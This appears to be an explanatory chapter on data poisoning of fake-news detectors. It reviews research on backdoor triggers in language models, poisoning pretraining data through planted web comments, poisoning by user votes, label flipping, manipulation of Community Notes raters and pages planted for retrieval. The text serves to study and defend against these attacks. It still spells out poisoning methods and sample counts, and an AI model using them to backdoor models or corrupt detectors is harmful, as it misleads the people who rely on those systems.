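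### When the absolute number matters

Work on large language models seems to contradict this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack was meant to create a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger, so that the model would produce gibberish whenever it met the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

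The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The effect of the 250 documents stayed about the same even though they made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016%, less than a twentieth of that share, for the largest.

The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing model with poison shares between 0.1% and 5%, this time to make it switch from English to German when the trigger appeared. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The outcome again depended on the number of poisoned samples, although the number of clean ones varied from 1,000 to 100,000. Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor only slowly.

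Logistic regression offers a simple explanation for the difference. Give the trigger its own feature, which is 1 in the poisoned articles and 0 in all others. In the condition for that feature's weight, every clean article is multiplied by zero and drops out:

Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ) = 0, summed over the poisoned articles only

If all the poisoned articles have the label "fake", the sum reaches zero only as p approaches 1 for each of them. The trigger's weight therefore keeps rising until training ends or a penalty on large weights stops it. Clean articles don't contain the trigger, so they don't directly change its weight, however many there are. A language model is far more complicated, but clean text still doesn't train it to unlearn a phrase that never occurs in that text.

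Adding clean data can even make a trigger attack more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The training data also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network classified 9.8% of new images of those four digits as 7 when they had the patch. When the training data also included 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

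In the original data, the patch always appeared with the shapes of the digits 0 to 4, so the network could attribute the label 7 to either. The clean images ruled out the shapes as the explanation. In a similar experiment with language models, Clarke and colleagues found that the effect vanished without a trigger and required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In attacks of this kind, a falling share of poisoned examples can mean the attack is getting stronger.

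### False claims without a trigger

Falsehoods about a known subject differ from triggers because the training data usually contain the truth as well. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued training language models on statements about 52 items, such as the capital of France, and varied the share of false statements. When 10% were false, the models preferred the false answer in 5–9% of cases. They did so in 27–33% of cases when 50% were false, and in more than 55% when at least 90% were false. All these shares of false statements are far above the 0.0035% that was enough for a trigger.

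The two kinds of share aren't directly comparable, however. Churina and colleagues measured the share of false statements among statements about the same facts, with no unrelated text in the training data. Because the length of training was fixed, a higher share also meant more false statements, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the share from the effect of the number.

Poisoning without a trigger also seems to take more documents in absolute terms. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that making a language model treat a false fact as true typically takes 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents, and more if the fact is implausible. That is at least eight times the 250 documents that implanted a trigger, though the models and the measures of success differed.

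Evidence from classifiers is less clear. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) describes trigger-based attacks on text classifiers with poison shares from 0.5% to 10%. Here too, the number of poisoned texts rose with their share. On IMDB film reviews, nearly all attacks succeeded once the share reached 1–2%. On a hate speech dataset, the success rate was zero at 0.5% and reached only 0.6 at 10%. Accuracy on clean text stayed at about 0.90 throughout.

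*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), an earlier benchmark for image classifiers, separated the share of poisoned examples from their number by keeping the share at 1% while changing the size of the training set. Attack success rose or fell with no consistent trend, so the share alone was not enough to describe the attack.

### What counts for a news classifier

The reservoir report from the opening example contains no trigger, because the attacker didn't write it. Most of its features, such as attributed quotations and a sober tone, also occur in thousands of genuine articles. Training on those articles moves the weights back towards "genuine", so the more of them the store holds, the more articles the attacker has to inject. The finding of Souly and colleagues gives no reason to expect that a few hundred articles would be enough regardless of the store's size for a detector based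 on such features, like the random forests of Horne and colleagues.

A detector that counts words is more exposed because it has a separate weight for every word, including the reservoir's name, which may hardly occur in the rest of the store. Suppose that 40 genuine articles in an eight-week store mention the name, as do all 400 poisoned ones. The poisoned articles are 4.8% of the store but 91% of the articles that name the reservoir. If no clean article mentioned the name, it would act as a trigger that was already in the target. Genuine articles about other reservoirs might then strengthen the attack, as the clean digits did for Clarke and colleagues, because the detector would learn to associate only this name with the label "fake".

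The overall poison share can therefore mislead, and the share among articles similar to the target is a better guide. The balance of labels also matters. If only 200 of the 1,000 clean articles each week are fake, the 400 poisoned articles make up 20% of the articles labeled "fake" in the eight-week store.

The language-model result applies most directly to a different attack, in which the attacker wants their own fake articles to get past the detector. The attacker could place an unusual phrase in articles that enter the store as "genuine" and later use the same phrase in fake ones. This is a backdoor as Souly and colleagues use the term, and many detectors are fine-tuned language models, like the models in their last experiment. That experiment used 1,000 to 100,000 clean samples, a range that includes the size of every store in the worked example. A few hundred poisoned articles might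 therefore work as well in week 40 as in week 14, in which case keeping more old news would do little to stop them.

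## How false articles and false labels get into the training data

A poisoned sample consists of a text that the operator collects and a label that misleads the detector about it. A false article labelled "fake" is ordinary training data, and so is an accurate report labelled "genuine". An attacker who wants the reservoir report flagged has to get similar articles into the store and get them labelled "fake", and these two steps usually depend on different people.

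### Getting a text collected

False articles are hardest to add to a collection drawn from a fixed list of outlets. Horne and colleagues used a collection that followed the RSS feeds (machine-readable lists of new articles) of 48 outlets and captured nearly everything they published. Only someone who controls one of those outlets can add articles directly, and they can add as many as they like. The average outlet published about 83 articles a week and supplied about 2% of all the articles, and about 3% of those used to separate the 16 unreliable outlets from the 16 mainstream ones.

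Far more people can add to the training data of detectors that train on social media posts. On X's Community Notes, volunteers propose short corrections to posts and rate each other's proposals. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system called the Community Writer that drafts such notes. Its Notable Post Model, a small neural network, predicts whether a post will receive a helpful note.

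The Notable Post Model trains on posts from feeds that X compiles from users' requests. A post can enter the largest feed after just one user asks the chatbot Grok whether it is true. An attacker needs little more than an account to plant posts there, but the many other posts would dilute them. The feed held about 683,000 posts over four weeks in June 2026, so a hundred planted posts would have made up 0.015% of it.

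### Comments on other people's pages

Comment sections let an attacker put text on a page that belongs to someone else. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often such text would end up in the training data of a language model. They followed planted comments through three stages:

1. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found comments on 3.4% of them.
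2. In stored copies of pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers, 37.5 words long on average. They then ran a program that extracts the main text of a page. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
3. They applied the filters used for Dolma 3, an openly published training set. Rules about length, repetition and the like kept 28.8% of the pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality filter 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three.

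The product of these rates is the chance that a randomly chosen page carries a planted comment into the training data:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

This is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to plant 250 documents, which was enough for a backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Most attempts would fail because the page has no comments. A comment on a page that the crawler collects has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data.

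The filters accept or reject whole pages, and they removed most planted comments this way. Pages with their original comments passed at a similar rate, 7.2%, so the filters weren't detecting the planted comments themselves. Using a language model to reword the planted comments over several rounds didn't significantly increase the share that passed.

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training on them, which removes some kinds of poisoned text more than others. When GPT-4o-mini paraphrased poisoned pages, strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of them and trigger phrases in 6.7%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. Rephrasing therefore protects somewhat against backdoors but much less against false claims in ordinary prose, which are the greater concern in news. Attackers could not use advertisements to insert text. Graf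 and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots and found no text advertisements in the pages as the crawler stored them.

The estimate comes entirely from simulation, because posting on real websites could have harmed their users. It also depends on one set of filters, and some sites may block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in a stored page. In a separate count, only 23% of the pages with comment systems accepted comments without an account.

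These results matter partly because many news detectors are built on pre-trained language models. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, their largest model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, up from 52.5% without poisoning. After further training as a chat assistant, its preference rate was only 2.6 percentage points above that of an unpoisoned model. Training a model as a detector might weaken the effect in the same way, but Graf and colleagues didn't test that.

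If a news scraper keeps comments as often as the extraction program did, it will store readers' comments as part of the article, under the article's label. A comment under a reputable newspaper's report would then be labelled "genuine", although its author has no connection with the newspaper.

### Who supplies the label

Labels come from four main sources, which differ in who can corrupt them and how quickly they arrive.

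| Source of the label | Who can corrupt it | What it takes | When the label arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the outlet | The outlet or the rating organisation | Control of a rated outlet | At once |
| Professional fact-checkers | A dishonest fact-checker, or someone who deceives an honest one | Misleading people who check claims for a living | After an investigation, but at once for copies of a checked post |
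| Users' notes | Coordinated groups of users | Enough accounts that meet the entry rules | On X, one to three days after the post on average, if at all |
| The model's own verdicts | Anyone who can write a text that the model confidently misjudges | No access to labels | At once |

Source-level labelling gives each article a label based only on its publisher, so an outlet with a poor rating can get any text labelled "fake" by publishing it. If such an outlet ran forty accurate, soberly written reports about reservoirs, all forty would enter the training data as fake news. The outlet wouldn't have to break into any system or publish anything false, and its poor rating could still be a fair judgement of its record.

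Horne and colleagues, who also simulated an outlet that publishes genuine news, used ratings from two groups of experts, NewsGuard and Open Sources. They classed an outlet as unreliable if either group rated it poorly, and as mainstream only if its NewsGuard credibility score was above 90. An attacker could therefore get genuine text labelled "fake" much more easily than false text labelled "genuine". The latter would require taking over a respected outlet or building up a reputation and then abusing it. A new site has no rating, so an attacker who doesn't already have a poorly rated outlet would have to set up a site and wait for the raters to notice it.

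Operators accept this weakness because outlet ratings are cheap and quick to apply. Horne and colleagues argue that timely retraining requires source-level labels, since checking articles one by one doesn't scale and works poorly for new stories.

Fact-checkers are harder to mislead, and they judge the content itself. On Meta's platforms they can rate a post "false", "altered" or "partly false", and the person who posted it can appeal. But a single verdict can affect many posts, because automated systems also apply the fact-checker's label to duplicates of the claim (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). If an operator trained a detector on all the labelled copies, one wrong verdict could produce thousands of wrong labels. An error by the matching program could do the same even if the fact-checker was right.

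### Notes and the people who rate them

Users' notes need no professional staff, but they often arrive late or not at all. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (Oversight Board, 2026) collects research on X's programme. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had little data on Meta's own notes. In one study, 8.3% of proposed notes were eventually published, after an average delay of 26 hours. In another, the average was 65.7 hours after the original post. A third study covered misleading posts for which someone had written an accurate note. In 74% of cases, users never saw that note.

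These gaps matter if an operator treats a post without a note as genuine. The Notable Post Model learns from a similar label, which records whether a post received a helpful note. Miller and colleagues report that a note effectively needs ten ratings to be shown, so the model learns to predict whether enough people will see the post as well as whether it is true. That suits a model built to choose posts worth writing about, but the same labels would be a poor basis for a general fake news detector.

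A group can corrupt such labels by voting down accurate notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations with 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. Dishonest raters who made up 20% of the total could break the system even when the honest ones were neither polarised nor biased. Polarisation and bias made the attack easier.

Getting a false note published is probably harder, because people who usually disagree would have to endorse it. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about Covid-19 vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. An attacker can therefore more easily keep a fake post from being marked than get a genuine one marked as misleading, which is roughly the opposite of the weakness in outlet ratings. This makes notes less useful to someone who wants the reservoir report flagged. The protection depends on the raters, though, and the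 Oversight Board warns that misleading notes could be published where a society's majority groups agree on them.

Ordinary user reports, where people flag a post, lack even this test of agreement. A detector trained on the number of reports would favour whoever had the most accounts.

### A detector that labels its own training data

When a model's own predictions become training labels, an evasion attack can also poison the training data, without the attacker having to tamper with the labels directly. In C2EFND, for example, a fake article that fools both models can enter the next round of training labelled "genuine".

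Self-labelling is less useful for making a detector flag a genuine article. Accurate reports that the detector already scores at p = 0.2 would correctly get the label "genuine", so the attacker would first need texts that resemble the target but that the detector already classifies as fake. Labels that match the detector's predictions also change its weights relatively little, so self-labelling tends to reinforce existing mistakes and introduces new ones slowly.

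### Poisoning a model through users' votes

Many chatbots let users vote on replies, and developers may use the votes to train the next version. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a user who can only write prompts and vote could teach a language model false facts. Because the user can't write the reply, the attack prompt gave the model a true and a false statement and told it to choose one at random. The simulated attacker then upvoted the false statement and downvoted the true one.

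The main tests used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and 2,000 training examples. Of these, 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. One false claim was that an invented animal, the "wag", existed. In multiple-choice questions about invented entities, the model gave the false answer 5% of the time before the attack, 51% afterwards, and 65% when the attack prompts also contained the question the attacker wanted to influence. For false financial news, the rate of false answers rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

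With 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, as in the backdoor experiments of Souly and colleagues. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned votes all push the model in the same direction, and that ordinary votes do little to cancel this effect because they concern other matters.

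The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its earlier answers about invented entities and financial news. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers at the original 10% poison share. A different training method, DPO, produced effects of about 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. These are far smaller than the main results, though Hillel and colleagues call them comparable.

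A detector also chooses between fixed answers, so the multiple-choice results are probably the better guide to how one would behave. But the experiments didn't involve a news detector, and the researchers assembled the votes themselves instead of attacking a real service.

X trained a version of Grok on users' judgements in Community Notes data so that it would write notes people find helpful, and the Community Writer uses this version. An attacker would have a harder task than in the experiment, because a note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

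### Labels on the large platforms in 2026

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end professional fact-checking in the United States and introduce community notes. To write notes, users must be over 18 and have an account more than six months old, with either a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta admits them gradually and at random from a waiting list, which makes it harder for a group to join at the same time. Rating notes may become easier than writing them, because Engadget, in *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*, reported a test in which anyone who saw a note could rate it.

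Only about 900 notes were published in the first six months, according to The Decoder's article *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match for AI disinformation*. By September 2026 Meta counted more than 50,000. In the European Union, where the old programme continues, fact-checking labels covered more than 49 million pieces of content in 2025.

The gap in human judgements is much smaller than the gap between these totals, because each copy of a post needs its own note while a fact-check spreads to copies automatically. Coverage by notes still appears poor. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found that notes on Instagram covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked.

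Fact-checking continues outside the United States, but Meta renewed the contracts for 2026 with less money, according to media reports cited by the Oversight Board. In September 2026 Meta began testing notes in 16 Latin American countries. *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) described this as a step towards replacing fact-checkers there. Mündges adds that Meta discourages fact-checkers from labelling posts by publishers outside their own country, so posts by American publishers may go unlabelled abroad too. Meta still removes a narrower class of misinformation, such as claims likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, and its *Community Notes PAO* (2026) states that trusted third parties help identify it.

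In June 2026, X's Community Writer software wrote 52% of the "user notes" shown on X, although people still decided which notes appeared. X had trained the software partly on the outcomes of earlier notes. A detector trained on today's notes would therefore learn partly from another model's choices about which posts to correct. Notes are replacing fact-checkers but also depend on them, since fact-checkers are among the sources that published notes on X cite most often.

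No platform appears to disclose how often it retrains a news detector. X comes closest, but only for a separate program that scores notes. X's documentation page *Open-source code* says this program runs "as often as possible" on the newest data. Miller and colleagues paused changes to the Community Writer's models during their four weeks of measurements, which suggests that X otherwise updates them but doesn't show how often. Without a published schedule, an outsider can't tell when a planted post would begin to affect verdicts.

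### A documented attack on labels

The clearest real case of manipulation involved corrective notes on X rather than a detector's training data. Indicator, a news site, found five X accounts that seemed to work together during the 2024 British election. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on posts they wanted to protect and submitted notes saying that no correction was needed. On 84 posts by the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and others connected with the Conservative Party, an unusually high proportion of notes lost their "helpful" status and disappeared. Indicator couldn't establish who was behind the accounts, and some of the accounts' objections were justified.

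A small group of accounts has more influence on a note when few others rate it, so five accounts could matter even though they are far fewer than 20% of all raters. According to The Decoder, a published note can still change for two weeks. An operator who copies labels during that time could record one that later disappears, but waiting gives such a group more time to act.

If X had been training a detector on these notes, the campaign would have poisoned its labels, but there is no evidence that X was doing so. It also isn't known whether anyone has poisoned a deployed news detector. The attacks by Siciliano and colleagues and by Horne and colleagues were simulations. A successful targeted attack would be hard to see from outside, so the lack of a well-known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

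### Looking up the news instead of retraining

A detector that searches for recent reports can handle new events without changing its weights. The Community Writer partly works this way. Its two writing models search the web and X before deciding whether a post needs a note. One also receives a list of the sources that users suggested most often when they asked for a note.

This moves the attacker's point of entry from the training data to the collection being searched. The attacker needs a page or post that the search will find and the model will treat as credible, and no longer needs a misleading label or has to wait for retraining. The effect can begin as soon as the search finds the page and should end when the page disappears from the results. In this respect the attack resembles a hostile comment under an article.

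New rumours are probably the easiest subject for such an attack, since a planted page has few reliable reports to compete with. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, a first-hand account of building an AI note writer for election claims, notes that rumours usually concern something suspicious that has supposedly just happened, and that reliable information about it can be hard for an AI system to find. Polling hours, by contrast, are easy to check on official websites.

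The Community Writer has some safeguards. It can decline to write a note if it finds too little evidence, and another model compares images in the post with those in the cited source. Human raters then judge the note. Miller and colleagues measured how raters received the notes, but that doesn't show how well the system resists planted sources.

Users' ratings also change some of the system's behaviour, again without retraining. Before submitting a note, the system shows a language model the 100 most recent notes that raters found helpful and the 100 most recent that raters rejected or the system deleted because of poor ratings. The model blocks drafts that repeat the mistakes of the rejected notes. Dishonest ratings could therefore affect the next drafts almost immediately, and would keep doing so until newer notes replaced the affected ones.

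A planted article affects a detector for longer if the detector saves information from it. In the knowledge-graph detector described earlier, false statements from a planted article can remain in the graph after the article is gone, so the operator has to find and delete them there.

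## How added articles change the verdict on an article nobody altered

At the next retraining, a planted article with a misleading label changes the weights the detector uses to score the target article. The attacker therefore has to plant articles that shift those weights toward the desired verdict on the target. Siciliano and colleagues describe two ways of choosing these articles.

In Most Confidence Mislabeling, the attacker picks a sample that the detector classifies with high confidence, flips its label, and adds it. To get the reservoir report flagged, they would add an article that the detector classifies as genuine with near certainty, but label it "fake". That article can be unrelated to water or bacteria. In Target Label Flipping, the attacker adds a copy of the target with the wrong label.

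Target Label Flipping is easy against a detector with source-level labels, because a poorly rated outlet only has to republish the newspaper's report word for word. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model. Most Confidence Mislabeling requires some idea of which articles the detector classifies with high confidence. The attacker could learn this by submitting articles to the detector or training a substitute on similar data. But the planted articles don't have to resemble the target, so an operator who searches the store for near-copies of a disputed report may not find them.

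### The pull of one flipped label

Each article pulls on the weights by (p − y)x, so the force of a label depends on how far it is from the detector's current opinion. Suppose an article has z = −4, which gives p = 0.018. If it enters the store as "genuine", the error p − y is 0.018. If it enters as "fake", the error is −0.982. The features are the same in both cases, so the flipped label gives a gradient about 55 times as large, in the opposite direction:

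(1 − p) / p = 0.982 / 0.018 ≈ 55

This ratio equals e^(−z), so it grows exponentially with the detector's confidence.

| Detector's p | Error if labelled "genuine" | Error if labelled "fake" | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 4 |
| 0.018 | 0.018 | −0.982 | 55 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | −0.999 | 999 |

The ratio overstates the attack's strength. It rises mainly because the error under the correct label approaches zero, while the error under the flipped label can never exceed 1. An article at p = 0.5 already gives an error of 0.5 when planted as "fake", so based on error alone, a confidently classified article is at most twice as useful to the attacker. Any further advantage has to come from the article's features. In a linear detector, articles with extreme scores tend to have large feature values, which scale up the gradient.

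The toy detector from the beginning shows both effects. It has a weight of −0.6 for attributed quotations, and the target, with two quotations, gets p = 0.23. If the detector learns one example at a time, planting article i as "fake" changes the target's z by

Δz = η(1 − pᵢ)(xᵢ · x_t + 1)

where x_t is the target's list of features and the 1 comes from the constant b. With η = 0.1, a flipped copy of the target adds 0.1 × 0.77 × (2 × 2 + 1) = 0.38, which accounts for the earlier rise to p = 0.31. Now take a genuine article with seven quotations, which the detector scores at p = 0.015. Planted as "fake", it adds 0.1 × 0.985 × (7 × 2 + 1) = 1.48. The target's p jumps to 0.57, and a single article has changed the verdict. Compared with the copy of the target, the planted article's error is 1.3 times as large and its feature term is three times as large.

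Operators often rescale features so that no single count dominates, which would shrink this effect. The attack fails if the planted article and the target share no features, because xᵢ · x_t is then zero and only the constant b moves the target's score. Against a detector that counts words, an attacker would therefore need a confidently classified article that shares words with the target.

### One label, one vote

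The 55-to-1 ratio holds only at the detector's weights before the update. In a full refit, training raises p for the mislabelled article. As p rises, the pull of the flipped label weakens and the pull of correct labels on similar articles strengthens, until all the pulls cancel out.

Suppose the store holds 55 genuine articles with identical features, and the model is flexible enough to fit them separately from everything else. If the attacker adds k flipped copies, the pulls balance where

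55p = k(1 − p), so p = k / (55 + k)

After a refit, p equals the share of copies with the flipped label, so one flipped copy alongside 55 correct ones gives p = 1/56, or 0.018. At that score, the flipped copy pulls 55 times as hard as each correct copy, but the 55 correct copies together balance it. The attacker needs 56 flipped copies to push p above 0.5.

When the group is small, a few added copies can change the verdict. Suppose a store of 10,000 articles contains six genuine reports of a new event, all with identical features, perhaps because six newspapers printed the same agency text. If the model can fit them separately, adding seven copies with flipped labels gives p = 7/13 = 0.54, and the detector flags the story. Those seven copies make up 0.07% of the store. The other 9,994 articles don't offset them, because they don't affect how the model fits this group. If the operator flags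 articles only above p = 0.8, it takes 25 copies instead of seven.

The number of copies needed depends heavily on whether the model can fit the group separately. Neural networks often can. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a study in which deep models fitted completely random labels with no training errors, though they then failed on new data. A linear model with a hundred or so style features can't fit the group separately, because the six reports share every weight with thousands of other articles. A strong penalty on large weights also makes it harder for a model to treat a small group as an exception. Seven copies are therefore enough under conditions that suit the attacker, but many detectors would require more.

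*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this argument. It considers n training samples from k separate groups and a learner that decides on each group using only that group's samples. An attacker can choose at most n/k poisoned samples that leave the learner with less than an even chance of returning the same model as before. This is because the smallest group contains at most n/k samples on average, and the attacker only needs to outvote that group. With 10,000 articles about 500 unrelated stories, the limit is 20 poisoned articles. The attacker needs fewer articles for the most exposed story when the news is more varied.

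### Why new stories are most exposed

Correctly labelled reports about a story protect it from attack, and a new story has few of them. A national event may have hundreds within a day, after which seven copies have little effect. The reservoir story may never have more than a handful, so it stays easy to attack for as long as anyone cares about the detector's verdict on it.

Slow labelling adds to the problem. Outlet ratings are available immediately, but fact-checks and users' notes arrive later. If an operator combines these sources and retrains soon after the event, the flipped copies could be the only labelled reports about it.

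Wang and colleagues give a more general reason why rare subjects are vulnerable. They compare two possible worlds with the same articles, six in every 10,000 of which are about the event. These reports are true and labelled "genuine" in one world, and false and labelled "fake" in the other. To judge the event correctly, the detector has to tell from its training data which world it is in. The worlds differ only in the labels of these reports, so the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability of any outcome, is δ = 0.0006.

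Wang and colleagues proved that a learner needs a number of clean samples at least proportional to 1/δ (about 1,700 here) to tell two such worlds apart with a given reliability. They also proved that an attacker can make the worlds indistinguishable by changing δn samples on average. Because the event is rare, the detector has to collect many articles before it sees one, but an attacker can reverse the evidence by changing only a few. In a store of 10,000, that is six articles, though an attacker who can only add articles would need somewhat more.

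Wang and colleagues' conjecture also implies that some stories are easier to poison than others, so a detector's average resistance doesn't reliably predict its resistance on a particular story.

An operator can't simply make the detector ignore small groups of articles, because it has to respond to the first few labelled reports of a new event to learn about it quickly. An attacker can supply those reports, so the detector is easiest to sway on new events.

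### The test on artificial data

Siciliano and colleagues tried both attacks on 10,000 artificial points. Each point has a single number x in place of the features of an article. They trained two logistic regressions, which differ in how they compute z:

linear: z = w₁x + b

quadratic: z = w₂x² + w₁x + b

In the linear model, p either only rises or only falls as x increases, so it crosses 0.5 at most once. In the quadratic model, p can change direction once, so it can cross 0.5 twice. For example, the model could classify articles in the middle of the range as genuine and those at both ends as fake.

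The linear model fell more easily to Most Confidence Mislabeling. The quadratic model resisted that attack but fell to Target Label Flipping.

A smaller invented example shows how the curves can produce this pattern. Take 1,000 articles at just three values of x, with the target in the middle group:

| x | Articles | Labelled "fake" | p before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 650 | 0 | close to 0 |
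| 0 (target) | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 250 | 200 | 0.8 |

Solving the balance equations for a full refit, without any penalty on the weights, gives the number of planted articles that pushes the target's p above 0.5:

| Attack | Linear model | Quadratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Most Confidence Mislabeling (flipped copies at x = −5) | 15 | No number is enough |
| Target Label Flipping (flipped copies at x = 0) | 66 | 61 |

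Before the attack, the linear model gives the far group z = −15, so each article planted there as "fake" has a loss of about 15. The model can reduce this loss only by moving its whole line. With 15 planted articles, the slope of the best-fitting line drops from 2.8 to 0.85, and the middle group's p rises. The far group's p is still only 0.014 and the mostly fake group's is 0.70, so both keep their verdicts, and only the target's group crosses the threshold.

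The quadratic model has three adjustable numbers, enough to fit three groups exactly. It can bend upwards at the far end and leave the target at 0.2, however many articles the attacker plants at that end. The same flexibility makes it vulnerable to articles planted at the target itself, where 61 flipped copies and the 20 existing "fake" labels outnumber the 80 "genuine" ones. The attacker needs a few more copies against the linear model because it can't raise its prediction for the middle group without also changing its predictions for the neighbouring groups.

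With x spread over thousands of different values, a quadratic model's single bend can't isolate every point, so the model would only partly resist the first attack. The linear result also depends on how far the confidently classified articles lie from the decision boundary. If the 650 genuine articles sat at x = −1 instead of −5, Most Confidence Mislabeling would take 249 copies and Target Label Flipping 205, which reverses the order. So a linear detector is more exposed to the first attack when some articles lie very far from the boundary, but not necessarily otherwise.

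The experiment by Siciliano and colleagues used no text, no real news and no defence. The paper shows the numbers of planted samples only in graphs, which makes it hard to compare them with what a real publisher could plant. It also doesn't mention a penalty on large weights, which would limit how sharply the quadratic curve could bend. Siciliano and colleagues call their six-page work in the 2025 conference proceedings a position paper, and they planned to test on real news next.

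### Relabelling real text

Research on explaining and contesting decisions provides the closest test of how many labels it takes to change one verdict on real text. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) looked for the smallest set of training examples whose relabelling would reverse a logistic regression's prediction on a chosen item, without changing the item itself.

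Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they used an influence function, an approximation of how a refit responds to a small change in the data. For logistic regression, relabelling a genuine article i as "fake" changes the target's probability by about

Δp_t ≈ p_t(1 − p_t) · (x_t · H⁻¹xᵢ) / n

The matrix H measures how strongly the stored articles hold the weights in place in each direction. It is the average of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the store, plus a term for the penalty on large weights. The weights move easily in directions where few stored articles lie, such as that of a word that appears only in reports about a new event. This also helps explain why new stories are exposed. The factor p_t(1 − p_t) is small when the detector already gives the target a probability near 0 or 1, so a confident verdict moves slowly at first.

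The confidence pᵢ of the relabelled article doesn't appear in the formula. Relabelling has the same effect as removing a correctly labelled copy and adding a copy with the flipped label. The effect of the removal is proportional to pᵢ and that of the addition to 1 − pᵢ, so pᵢ cancels out when they are added. When the model is sure that an article is genuine, nearly all of the effect comes from the added copy. Someone who can only publish articles should therefore do almost as well as someone who can change labels in the store, at least for small attacks.

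Yang and colleagues ranked the training examples by estimated influence, relabelled them from the top until the estimate crossed the threshold, and then retrained the model to check. They also counted how many examples they would have to delete to get the same result:

| Task | Training examples | Relabelled, on average | Deleted, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 6,920 | 138.5 (2.0%) | 636.8 (9.2%) |
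| Hate speech or not | 9,632 | 49.3 (0.5%) | 411.6 (4.3%) |
| Loan defaults (not text) | 21,120 | 67.0 (0.3%) | 440.4 (2.1%) |

Deleting takes roughly five to eight times as many examples, as one would expect if the flipped labels do most of the work.

After relabelling and retraining, the prediction flipped for between 39% and 87% of test items, depending on the dataset and features, although the paper's abstract states that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples can always flip a prediction. The success rate was lowest for graded essays and highest for hate speech. Models that used features from BERT, a pre-trained language model, usually took more relabelling to flip than models that counted words. On hate speech, a few relabelled examples were sometimes enough to overturn a high-confidence prediction, so a target's p isn't a reliable measure of its safety.

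In another experiment, Yang and colleagues randomly mislabelled a growing share of the training examples. With up to 30% mislabelled, the model's accuracy didn't noticeably fall, but flipping a prediction took fewer relabelled examples. Source-level labels also contain many errors, and an operator who watches only accuracy could miss how much easier those errors make an attack.

None of these tasks is news classification. The search also assumes the attacker knows the whole training set and can change any label in it, but a publisher knows and controls far less. The counts are therefore closer to what an ideal attacker would need than to what an ordinary one would need.

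### Flipped labels and a fine-tuned language model

Jagielski and colleagues tested a more realistic attacker, who can only add samples and doesn't know the training data. Their attack targets a subpopulation, a group of similar items. *Fragile Giants* (2024) explains that such an attack targets a distribution rather than the fixed list of items in an ordinary targeted attack, so the damage extends to items that don't exist yet. For news, those would be all future reports on the same story.

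To test the attack on text, Jagielski and colleagues trained BERT on 12,500 IMDB film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. They sorted reviews into 100 clusters according to BERT's internal representation. The attacker took the reviews in the chosen cluster from a separate set of 12,500, flipped their labels and added them to the training data. The researchers then measured how much the error rate rose on new, unaltered reviews from that cluster. The table gives the average for the five clusters where it rose most.

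| Planted reviews per original review in the cluster | Only BERT's last block retrained | All of BERT retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 1 | 2.9 points | 12.9 points |
| 2 | 6.1 points | 30.3 points |

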